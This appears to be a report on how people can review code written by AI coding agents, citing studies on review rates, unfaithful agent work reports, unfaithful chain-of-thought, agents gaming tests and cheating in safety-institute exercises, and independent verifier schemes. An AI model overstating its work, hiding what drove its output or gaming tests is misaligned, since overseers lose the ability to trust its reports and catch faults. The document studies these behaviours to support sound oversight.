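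The larger difference was in who reviewed the code. In the same projects, among pull requests that received a review, people alone reviewed 8% of those written by agents and 25% of those written by humans. AI tools reviewed the rest, alone or alongside people. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failing test. Duma and colleagues counted most other comments as human review, even just "thanks" or "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so their figures probably overstate how much of the code people assessed.

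Projects seem to merge a smaller share of agent-written changes without human review than they did at first. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of agents' merged pull requests in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to near the figure for human-written ones, about 14%. However, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agent-written changes, while 21.5% of human-written changes had no independent reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues point out that agents' changes get either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. For critical software, it makes more sense not to count that developer, because the person who wrote the request may share the agent's misreading of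 it.

Some projects treat agents' changes more strictly than people's. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied five repositories in which someone other than the author approved 35% of agent-written pull requests and 53% of human-written ones. Of the pull requests without such approval, the projects merged 12% of the agent-written ones and 61% of the human-written ones. Human authors merged most of their unapproved changes themselves. Almost all the agent-written pull requests came from one agent, Devin. A change from an agent's account usually needs a person to merge it, so the lower merge rate may reflect who can merge changes as much as how closely anyone read the code.

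All these records come from public projects. Banks and carmakers rarely publish theirs, and their reviewers may be stricter or under more pressure.

### Automation bias and declining vigilance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes and to look less hard for evidence against it. It is one cause of overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. A separate problem is vigilance decline. The psychologist Norman Mackworth showed that people become worse at noticing rare signals the longer they keep watch. Reviewing an agent's code can lead to both problems, since faults are rare and the reviewer may have many more changes to review.

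*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without the help of an automatically generated review. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the generated reviews redirected the developers' attention and led them to find more minor problems, but not more of the serious ones. The developers also did not save time or feel more confident. The automation in this experiment commented on code instead of writing it, but an agent's description of its own change might affect a reviewer's attention in a similar way.

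*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence on how reviewers change over time. The study covers 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The typical size of the changes stayed about the same. In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient generally.

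Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers who have seen many acceptable changes look less carefully. They stress that reviewers whose approval rates rose more also tended to comment less. But the agents received updates during 2025, and better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The study has no measure of code quality that could separate the two explanations. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably more because queues grew than because reviewers read more slowly.

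A follow-up paper, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), slightly weakens the case for habituation. It analysed 10,104 comments by the same group of reviewers. The reviewers wrote fewer comments, but their comments did not become less varied, less specific about the code or less likely to ask for action.

Agarwal and colleagues think this work conflicts with their finding that fewer agent-written changes now go without human review. Both could be true, because a project can send more changes to reviewers while each reviewer looks less closely. None of these studies counted the faults that reviewers missed, so the evidence that code reviewers become less vigilant is still indirect.

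### How many defects remain

This calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how review speed affects the number of defects missed. Suppose an agent submits a 10,000-line change with two serious defects per thousand lines, or 20 in total. If a reviewer finds a share *p* of them, 20 × (1 − *p*) remain. The detection rates below are assumptions, chosen to fit the general finding that reviewers miss more defects when they work faster.

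| Illustrative case | Slow review | Fast review |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 300 lines an hour | 3,000 lines an hour |
| Time needed | 33 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Share of serious defects found | 60% | 20% |
| Defects found | 12 | 4 |
| Defects remaining | 8 | 16 |

The slow review takes between 22 and 33 sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. At two sessions a day, that is roughly two to three and a half working weeks for a change that the agent may have written in an afternoon. The reviewer would encounter a serious defect every 500 lines on average, or once every 100 minutes. She could work attentively through a whole session with no serious defect to find, and vigilance tends to decline under these conditions.

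For critical software, the number of defects left in the code matters more than the number found per hour. The fast review finds 1.2 defects an hour and the slow one only 0.36, but the slow review finds eight more in total. It takes 30 extra hours, or less than four hours for each additional defect, which is worthwhile if one of them would have sent customers' transfers back twice. The assumed 20% may also be too high for the fast review, because 3,000 lines an hour is three times the speed at which, according to AgileConnection, the reviewer has probably stopped looking.

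The quality of the agent's code matters as much as the speed of the review. If the change had one serious defect per thousand lines instead of two, the fast reviewer would approve it with eight defects still in it, as many as the slow reviewer leaves at the higher rate. A team could justify faster reading if it had good evidence of the defect rate, but a quick reading of the diff will not provide that evidence. Splitting the change into smaller parts might help the reviewer find more defects, but at 300 lines an hour she would still need 33 hours.

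## How far a reviewer can rely on the AI's explanation

A reviewer who cannot spend 33 hours on a 10,000-line change may read the agent's explanation instead. For the ledger change, this might be a paragraph stating that the bank now refunds the €2 fee whenever a transfer comes back, that monthly statements stay the same, and that all tests pass. But the same agent wrote the code and the explanation, so if it misread the request, both may contain the same mistake.

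An explanation can be faithful to what the code does, to what led the AI to write it, or to both. Suppose the AI extended a bank's fee refund to cancelled transfers only because a test was failing. If it says the code now refunds the fee on cancelled transfers to follow the bank's policy, it describes the code correctly but gives a false reason for the change. An explanation that is faithful in both senses can still accompany faulty code, because the bank may never have wanted to refund those fees.

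### Four kinds of explanation

| Explanation | What it could be faithful to | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the change | The contents of the diff, and what the agent did and tested | Compare it with the diff and with the record of commands and test results |
| Comments in the code | What the neighbouring lines do | Run those lines, including on inputs the comment leaves out |
| The model's visible reasoning | What led the model to its output | Alter the request or the reasoning and see whether the output changes as expected |
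| Answers to a reviewer's questions | What the code does, or why the agent wrote it | Run the code, or rerun the agent on an altered request |

A comment may be accurate when the agent writes it but become false when someone later edits the code below it. Visible reasoning, also called a chain of thought, is the text that many models generate before their final output, though some products show users only a summary. When a reviewer asks a question, the agent generates a new answer, and once the original session has ended, it can base that answer only on the diff and whatever records remain.

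To approve the ledger change, the reviewer mainly needs to know what the code does. Why the agent wrote it that way matters when the cause could point to a hidden problem, such as a malicious instruction in a file the agent read, or code written only to pass a particular test.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents with their code and found a strong mismatch in 406 of them, or 1.7%.

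The formula for scoring each pull request combines three signals, each between 0 and 1: whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed (*a*), whether the agent edited the file types the description mentions (*b*), and whether the wording fits the type of task (*c*).

Score = 0.3*a* + 0.4*b* + 0.3*c*

If an agent describes new tests but edits no test files, *b* may fall to zero, which limits the score to at most 0.60. Any score below 0.61 counts as a strong mismatch. But the formula does not examine what the code does. A description of the ledger change could score close to 1 if it has a suitable length, mentions refunds and tests, and accompanies edits to both kinds of file. It would get the same score even if the code also refunded the fee on cancelled transfers.

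Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand to test the formula. It found about 55% of the mismatches they had identified (recall 0.548), and about 74% of the pull requests it flagged were real mismatches (precision 0.742). If those figures held for the full set, about 301 of the 406 flagged cases would be real, and the true total would be about 550, or 2.4%. This correction is rough because the researchers selected the 600 partly by score and used labelled data to choose the threshold.

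The 1.7% also leaves out subtler problems because Gong and colleagues counted partly matching descriptions as matching in that figure. A description that covers nine edits correctly and omits the tenth could fall into this group. On critical software, such an omission may be more dangerous than an obviously wrong description because the reviewer has less reason to suspect it.

The researchers classified 432 descriptions that partly or wholly mismatched the code. Of these, 45.4% claimed changes that the agent had never made, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were generic or unfinished. These percentages are shares of the mismatched descriptions, not of all the agents' pull requests.

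Projects merged 28.3% of the pull requests whose descriptions strongly mismatched the code, and 80.0% of the others. Reviewers may have noticed the mismatches, but some of these pull requests were probably just unfinished. The paper advises reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". GitHub Copilot had the highest mismatch rate, at 8.7%, and projects merged only 3.4% of its mismatched pull requests.

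### What agents report about their own work

Researchers find many more problems when they check an agent's individual claims against a record of its work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) examined 435 reports from agents to developers and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the record supported. This is compatible with the 1.7% because one such claim was enough for a report to count.

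The researchers also studied 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved, often after it had done some real work. One agent raised the default number of search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. The search page still requested 100 at a time, so the new default had no effect. Another agent reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the previous version. A release manager who relied on that report could have believed that a fix was in use when it was not.

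The sessions came from public projects whose developers had chosen to log their work, so the rate at a bank could be higher or lower. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a larger collection of 20,574 sessions. Agents had reported inaccurately on their own work in 22.58% of the episodes where developers corrected them or objected to their actions. The study could count only the false reports that developers noticed.

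Agents seem more reliable on simple facts, such as whether they ran the tests. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps that could be checked. The study still confirmed 13 cases in which agents claimed more than they had achieved. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared agents' final messages with their command logs in 18 runs for each of 14 configurations. It looked for claims that tests had passed when none had run, destructive commands that the agent failed to mention, and edits that the agent barely described. Most configurations had none of these problems, but they appeared in five Gemini CLI runs and two Claude Code runs.

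A reviewer can give more weight to "I ran the tests" than to "Refunds now work", because the second claim also depends on what the tests covered. Finishing a task also doesn't show that the agent did it correctly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that one model submitted work in every trial but solved only 44% of the tasks, according to an external check.

### Whether stated reasoning reflects what drove the output

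In a common test of visible reasoning, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B because of the hint, faithful reasoning should mention the hint. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that tried six kinds of hint. When models used a hint, the rate at which they disclosed it was often below 20%. Training that rewarded good final answers raised this rate at first, but it soon levelled off. A coding agent might copy an expected result from a test file and leave this out of its reasoning.

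A model's reasoning can also look much the same whichever conclusion it reaches. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, asked eight models 200 factual questions and gave them documents that contradicted what they had learned in training. When a model reached opposite conclusions on the same question, the two pieces of reasoning were 96% as similar as when it reached the same conclusion twice. A similarity score can miss a decisive word such as "not", so this evidence is weaker than that from the hint experiments. The study also found that reasoning written for users varied less with the decision than the models' internal reasoning did.

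Unfaithful reasoning takes different forms. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases where models should have stayed faithful to a source text. Claude Sonnet often argued that the source was misinformation before departing from it. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, more often departed from the source without mentioning this in its reasoning, so the reasoning gave a reader no sign of the departure.

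Other evidence is more favourable. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 research suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task well. Models trained to reason are also more faithful than others, though far from perfect, according to research reviewed in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). The reasoning behind a difficult ledger change may therefore be more informative than the reasoning behind an easy one, but it can still be incomplete. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that made a mistake in a written step and still reached the right answer without stating the correction.

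Much of this research used questions with short answers, so its percentages may not apply to large code changes. But it shows that a reviewer cannot rule out a hidden influence just because the AI's reasoning does not mention one.

Asking the model why it did something may not reveal the cause either. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) investigated a coding mistake by Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. In 26 of 30 attempts, the model's answer was that a function called with the inputs 10 and 2 would return random numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. This test showed that the names had caused the mistake.

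They also trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could when trained on the same data. The researchers therefore found no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour, though these models were far smaller than those behind leading coding agents. If a reviewer asks the agent why the ledger code treats a cancelled transfer as a returned one, she should take the answer as a hypothesis, which she could test by rerunning the agent with a clearer statement of the bank's policy.

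### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Earlier research outside programming gave reason to doubt that explanations help people judge AI advice. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people AI advice on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive and answering law school admission questions. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

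In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), participants solved mazes with an AI's suggestions. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion much easier to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the AI's answer. A route drawn through a maze does this because anyone can follow it. A paragraph that only assures a reviewer that the ledger handles duplicate messages doesn't help her verify the claim, but if it identifies the relevant lines and a test, she can start checking.

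In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 participants each reviewed nine small Python changes. GPT-4o advised them on whether to accept each change, with varying amounts of explanation.

| What participants saw | Average trust, out of 5 | Decisions that followed the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 3.41 | 67% |
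| Advice with reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| Advice with reasons, plus explanations linked to lines of code | 3.99 | 77% |

Participants trusted the AI most when they saw the fullest explanations, but followed its advice most often when they saw only the reasons. The researchers suggest that detailed explanations gave people more to disagree with. However, the difference between 89% and 77% was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. A programming error also made some combinations of changes and explanations more common than others, so differences between the changes may have affected the results.

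The experiment could not show whether explanations help reviewers catch an AI's mistakes. The advice always matched what the original project had decided, so participants had no wrong advice to reject. They followed the advice in 89% of their decisions when it came with reasons, but it is unknown whether they would have followed wrong advice as readily. Gao and colleagues propose a follow-up with deliberately wrong advice.

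*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 86 participants judged both correct and incorrect AI-generated assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a function's result. For the ledger, an assertion might require the balance to rise by exactly the transfer amount plus €2. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. They spent an average of 123 seconds on incorrect assertions they rejected and 97 seconds on those they accepted.

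Comments explaining the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. When a comment left out part of the condition, participants were less accurate than with a complete comment and more confident than with no comment. The functions were short and older models wrote the assertions, but the results suggest that an incomplete explanation can make a reviewer feel she understands code when she doesn't.

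A reviewer may miss flaws in code even when the AI's explanation describes it accurately. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked marketing and sales staff to find flaws in AI-written data analyses. Participants read everyday-language explanations that the researchers had corrected to match the code, and saw repeated warnings that the AI often made mistakes, but they still missed serious flaws. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of ten participants noticed, compared with eight of nine in a second survey when the explanation set out the method in separate steps.

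The samples were small, but participants were generally better at spotting faulty steps than missing ones. This is a problem for the head of payments if she relies on a description of the ledger change. She might object to a sentence about refunding cancelled transfers, but if the code has no duplicate check, a faithful description might not mention duplicates.

### How much an explanation should change a reviewer's confidence

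Bayes' rule shows how far evidence should change someone's confidence. Suppose a reviewer is initially 90% confident that a change is right. Among 1,000 such changes, 900 would be right and 100 wrong. Suppose the agent's explanation reads well for 95% of the right changes and 90% of the wrong ones. Then 855 right changes and 90 wrong ones would have explanations that read well.

Confidence after a good explanation = 855 ÷ (855 + 90) = 90.5%

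Now suppose she ignores the explanation and runs a test that passes 99% of correct changes and 20% of wrong ones. Then 891 correct changes and 20 wrong ones pass.

Confidence after a passed test = 891 ÷ (891 + 20) = 97.8%, or about 98%

The explanation raises the reviewer's confidence by only half a percentage point because it reads well almost as often for wrong code (90% of the time) as for right code (95%). To update her confidence, she multiplies her initial odds of 9 to 1 by the ratio of these rates, which is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. For the test, the ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.20, or 4.95.

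A bad explanation is more informative than a good one. It would accompany 45 correct changes and 10 wrong ones, so the chance that the code is wrong would rise from 10% to 18%. A reviewer therefore has good reason to check a change more closely when its description is confused, but a clear description hardly justifies checking less.

These rates are invented, but they can be roughly compared with real judgements from a study by Kaufman and colleagues. Participants accepted 73.9% of correct assertions and 51.0% of incorrect ones, a ratio of about 1.45. If a reviewer accepted correct and incorrect code at those rates, judging the code correct would raise her confidence in it from 90% to about 93%.

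Passing the test is also much weaker evidence if the test shares the code's mistake. If an agent misread the request and wrote both the code and the test, perhaps 80% of wrong changes would pass instead of 20%. A pass would then raise confidence in the change only to about 92%, which is why tests written without seeing the code are valuable.

### Rules for using explanations

A reviewer should use an explanation mainly to decide where to look. The ledger description might lead her to the refund function and a test for partial returns. She should then compare the description with the diff and examine any edits it leaves out. She should also consider cases that neither covers, such as duplicate messages, because an explanation can redirect her attention, as the generated reviews did in the experiment with 29 professional developers.

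Next, she should turn each important claim into a check that could prove it false.

| Agent's claim | Check |
|---|---|
| The bank refunds the fee on returned transfers | Return a €100 transfer in a test account and confirm that the balance rises by €102 |
| Duplicate return messages have no effect | Send the same message twice in succession, then again after 31 days |
| Monthly statements are still correct | Produce a statement for an account with a refund and compare it with totals worked out by hand |
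| All tests pass | Confirm which version the tests ran on and whether any of them cover cancelled transfers |

Yang and colleagues recommend concentrating on claims that affect what people accept, merge or deploy. They also want agents to state which version they checked, under what conditions, and what they did not check. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. If the agent had reported only what it had tested, the user would have known what still needed checking.

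Reviewers can check some claims about causes too. *Below the Stopwatch* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues, 2026) examined 82 pull requests in which agents claimed to have improved performance and gave a reason. Another agent, which was given the code but not the claims, wrote programs to exercise the code. The researchers then measured the software before and after each change. It ran faster in 32 cases and slower in 22, and the other 28 showed no clear difference. Measurements of the processor and operating system were consistent with the agent's stated reason in only 34 cases. One agent claimed to have made an application faster by loading items only when needed. The application did run faster, but it read 2.47 times as much data. The sample is small, and some of the programs may not have created the conditions in which a change would help.

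A reviewer should never count an explanation as evidence for itself. If the description, a code comment and the agent's answer all say that duplicate messages are harmless, she still has only one claim, and asking the agent whether it is sure adds little. A test result or command record can serve as evidence because it could have contradicted the claim, and session logs can preserve such records. After checking a claim, she should rely on the result of the check alone.

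### Human authors explain their code too

Reviewers also rely on the people who write code. A colleague may forget an edit, exaggerate what she tested or invent a tidy reason afterwards, and reviewers rarely repeat all her work. Demanding more from an agent can therefore seem unfair, especially as more than half of the practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' survey started with high trust in human-written code.

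This is a good argument for checking people's claims more carefully, and critical projects already do that, even when the author has an excellent record. Yang and colleagues cite an argument by Baltes and colleagues that reliance on AI assistants can likewise be based on an organisation's processes, not on the assistant alone.

A person's explanation may also be better evidence than an agent's. A developer who has misunderstood refunds will often struggle to explain them, while an agent can write fluently about code that is wrong. Suppose 95% of right human-written changes came with a good explanation, but only 50% of wrong ones did. The 50% is an assumption, but with these figures a good explanation would raise a reviewer's confidence that the change is right from 90% to 94.5%. Trusting one author's explanations more than another's would be justified if that author's wrong changes came with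 good explanations less often. The developer may remember what the payments team told her, and her colleagues know how reliable she has been.

One advantage of agents is that a team can rerun them with an altered request to test what influenced their work. The team can also record how often each kind of claim is accurate when checked. If an agent's statements about which tests it ran prove accurate in hundreds of cases, reviewers can reasonably check them less often, though they would need new evidence after the vendor changes the model.

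## Independent tests and second AI reviewers

A reviewer learns little from a passing test that could not have exposed the mistake. An agent that treats cancelled transfers as returned ones in the ledger code, for example, will probably make the same mistake in its tests.

### Why an agent's own tests are weak evidence

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, point out that an agent's own tests can mislead even when the agent reads the specification correctly and writes correct code. The tests may cover only some of what the code does, and if a later change breaks the untested behaviour, the tests will still pass.

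In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested how well coding agents perform when nobody else checks their work. They gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source projects. Each request built on the code the agent had left after the previous one. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agents were never told the results. The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, yet only 51% of the chains ended with software that passed every hidden test. The agents declared a request done once their own tests passed, and those tests barely lowered the chance that a mistake remained. A request that built on a mistake failed about twice as often as one that built on working code.

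An agent that works until the tests pass may find a way to pass them without meeting the specification. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, with some tests visible and others held back. High scores on the visible tests substantially overstated how well the software met its specification, especially on longer tasks. Some agents exploited the tests deliberately, but more often they built features that worked on their own but failed when combined.

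How often agents cheat depends heavily on the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in cybersecurity exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, five leading models broke the rules in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs without being prompted to. The institute treats these figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. The exercises involved breaking into systems, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary coding. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* looked for tampering in 504 coding steps by four agents and found no case where the agent's version passed its tests while the original tests failed. For a routine ledger change, incomplete tests are probably a more common problem than tampered ones.

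### Separating the builder from the verifier

Sion and April propose separating building from checking. A builder agent writes the software. A verifier agent, which has not seen the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, produces evidence about it. A person decides beforehand what evidence is needed and judges afterwards whether it is good enough. The builder's tests never count as evidence by themselves.

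One of their examples is a requirement that retrying a payment must never create a second transaction. Suppose a customer pays €100, the reply gets lost, and the app sends the request again. Payment services commonly handle this with an idempotency key, a unique reference that the app sends with the payment and every retry. If the service has already processed a payment with that key, it returns the earlier result without charging the customer again.

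Before anyone writes code, a person approves a Verification Contract. It breaks each requirement into guarantees that a test could prove false, and states what evidence each one needs. For payment retries, a guarantee might be that any number of requests with the same key leaves exactly one transaction. The contract also lists questions that the specification leaves open, such as whether an empty key is valid. An AI may draft the contract, but the builder cannot change it later to suit the code. The contract's length depends on the number of requirements and risks rather than the number of lines of code, so a person can still read it when the change is 10,000 lines long.

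**Tests written before the verifier sees the code.** The verifier receives the specification, the contract and the list of commands the software accepts, but not the code. It writes some tests with fixed examples, such as paying €100, retrying once and expecting one transaction. It also writes property-based tests, which state a rule that must hold for every input and use a program to generate many inputs that might break it. For payments, the program might generate thousands of sequences of payments, timeouts, logins, retries and refunds, and check after each that no key has produced two transactions. This can expose failing combinations that nobody would have thought to write down.

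A good property must also accept every correct program. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) therefore checks agents' properties against a correct implementation, an implementation that violates the specification, and valid alternatives that differ only in ways the specification allows. A test that checks for a particular error message would wrongly reject some of these alternatives if the specification requires only an error.

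The verifier then freezes its tests. Because the verifier has not seen the code, its tests cannot copy the code's mistakes, but the verifier and the code's author may both misread the specification in the same way.

**Tests written after seeing the code.** The verifier can now read the program and add tests, but it cannot edit the program or the frozen tests. It uses mutation testing to check whether its tests would detect a fault. A tool makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with a small deliberate fault. One mutant might omit the check for an earlier payment with the same key. If at least one test fails when run on a mutant, the tests have "killed" that mutant.

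Mutation score = mutants killed ÷ mutants that behave incorrectly

Suppose another mutant records the key after charging the customer instead of before. A retry that arrives during the charge would then bill the customer twice. If this mutant survives, none of the tests sends a retry during the charge, so the verifier knows to add one that does.

Fuzzing gives the software unusual or malformed inputs, such as an empty key, a million-character key or a key with symbols the database can't store. When nobody knows the exact correct output, the verifier can compare related runs. For example, a day's total should stay the same if the same payments arrive in a different order. For the most critical guarantees, a mathematical proof can replace tests.

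**Counterexamples.** When a test fails, the builder receives the sequence that broke the guarantee, but not the test code or a suggested fix. Withholding the test code keeps the builder from writing code just to pass the tests. The verifier does not repair the code, because it would then be checking its own work.

The person receives a report on each requirement instead of a single pass rate. In Sion and April's illustration, the report recommends blocking a change because retrying a payment after a timeout left two transactions. It also lists simultaneous retries to different copies of the server as "not verified", because the test environment could not reproduce them. If the builder fixed the first problem, the head of payments would still have to decide whether to accept the untested risk.

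Mutation scores show how much agents' tests can leave out. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) had agents write complete test suites for 165 open-source applications from detailed specifications alone. Each application had an average of 74 mutants, most of which violated a requirement that only one test in the reference suite checked. The best model, Claude Opus 5, killed 55.5% of the mutants, although 96.1% of its tests passed on the correct program. In one example, a command had to accept several file paths, and the mutant ignored all but one. GPT-5.6 Sol's test supplied only one path, so it passed on both the correct program and the mutant.

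The same models were much better at building the applications than at testing them. Programs that Claude Opus 5 wrote from the same specifications passed 91.8% of the reference tests. Giving agents a working copy of the application did not improve their mutation scores, so the main difficulty seems to have been choosing what to test. A suite can look thorough, with nearly every test valid, and still miss almost half of the faults.

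### Testing the scheme on 46 faults

Sion and April tested parts of their scheme on three small Python services: one that stores documents and takes payments, one that books rooms and one that lends equipment. They wrote the documents service themselves, and two AI models that had no other role in the study wrote the others. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received a specification with ten requirements and a few visible tests for each service. It wrote a program and its own tests, and could revise them for up to five rounds.

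The researchers then measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests detected. Each fault was one edit to a correct version of a service, and the visible tests missed all of them. The researchers ran the experiment five times per service, or 15 times in total.

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected | Tests that wrongly rejected correct software |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | 85.1% | 0.6% |
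| Same model in a fresh session, without seeing the code | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Same model in a fresh session, with the code | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Same model in a fresh session, first without the code and then with it | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5, first without the code and then with it | 85.1% | 2.3% |

The main comparison was between the builder's tests and those of the same-model verifier that worked in both stages. The verifier's tests detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder's did, the builder's detected one fault more often, and the two tied on the other 34. A split this uneven would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.006 after correction for two comparisons). On the two services written by other models, the verifier was ahead on seven faults, all in the room-booking service, and the builder was ahead on none.

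In one of the faults that the builder's tests missed, the service recognised a payment key only within one login session, when it should recognise the key for as long as it comes from the same user. A customer who lost the connection, logged in again and retried could pay twice. A similar fault affected how the service divides long lists into pages. Over the five runs, there were ten chances to detect these two faults. The builder's tests caught none, and the verifier's caught six. The builder had written correct code for both cases but had not tested them.

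The builder's final program was correct in all 15 runs, so the study shows that fresh verifiers wrote better tests, but not that they would have stopped a faulty release. Extra effort may explain part of the improvement, because the verifiers used an additional 67,000 to 126,000 tokens (small units of text) per run and the builder had no matching second attempt.

The results do not clearly favour writing tests before reading the code, either. The verifier that had the code from the start detected slightly more faults than the one that was never given it. But the code was always correct, so reading it could not pass on a mistake. Starting from the specification was more clearly useful for exposing ambiguities. In most runs, the same-model verifiers that started this way flagged that it was unclear whether an empty payment key was valid. The builder and the verifier that began with the code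 never did.

Using a model from another company did not improve detection. GPT-5.5 did worse than the same-model verifier on 13 faults, better on none and equally well on 33. The study tried only one such pair, so GPT-5.5 may simply have been worse at this kind of testing.

Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the verifiers' tests were false oracles, meaning tests that reject correct software. One failing test is enough to block a release, so even at this low rate, the two-stage verifier's tests would have blocked a correct program in 8 of the 15 runs.

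The researchers originally counted 14 blocked programs because an error in their own testing software left some tests without the inputs they needed, and those tests failed on every program. In one run, the builder identified the error and left its code unchanged. Sion and April conclude that people should see which tests the builder disputes and why, instead of just an instruction to block the release. They did not test whether this would improve people's decisions, and their study did not use the contracts or reports that the full scheme requires.

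### Separate checkers can make the same mistakes

People who work separately can still make the same errors. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on N-version programming, in which several teams each write a version of the same program and the system uses the majority output. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a missile-interception program from the same specification, without contact with one another. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

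In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents wrote using various models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. They had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but found the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Changing the language or the agent often did not prevent the error.

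Using several versions still helped. Single programs failed an average of 387 times in a million inputs, while groups of three that used majority voting averaged 131 failures. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419. But majority voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the group shares.

The same reasoning applies to people or AI models checking a change. Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, they will both miss 0.30 × 0.30, or 9%, of the faults. If their misses are correlated, the share is larger:

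Share missed by both = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of faults each checker misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both always miss the same faults. With *p* = 0.30 and *ρ* = 0.5, the share both miss is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.195, or 19.5%.

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Faults left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
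| 0 | 9.0% | 90 |
| 0.39 | 17.2% | 172 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 195 |
| 1 | 30.0% | 300 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the additional checker still reduces missed faults from 300 to 195, but a bank that assumed independence would expect only 90 to remain.

The 0.39 in the table is a real measurement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found this average correlation between the errors of nine AI models from seven families. They were judging how one sentence relates to another, so the figure for code may differ. Kohli calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information:

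Effective number of judges = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The majority vote of all nine was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%.

Better models may not be more independent checkers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) explains that with three or more checkers, even knowing the correlation for every pair is not enough to calculate how often all of them will fail together. A bank would have to measure how often that happens by giving all its checkers the same known faults.

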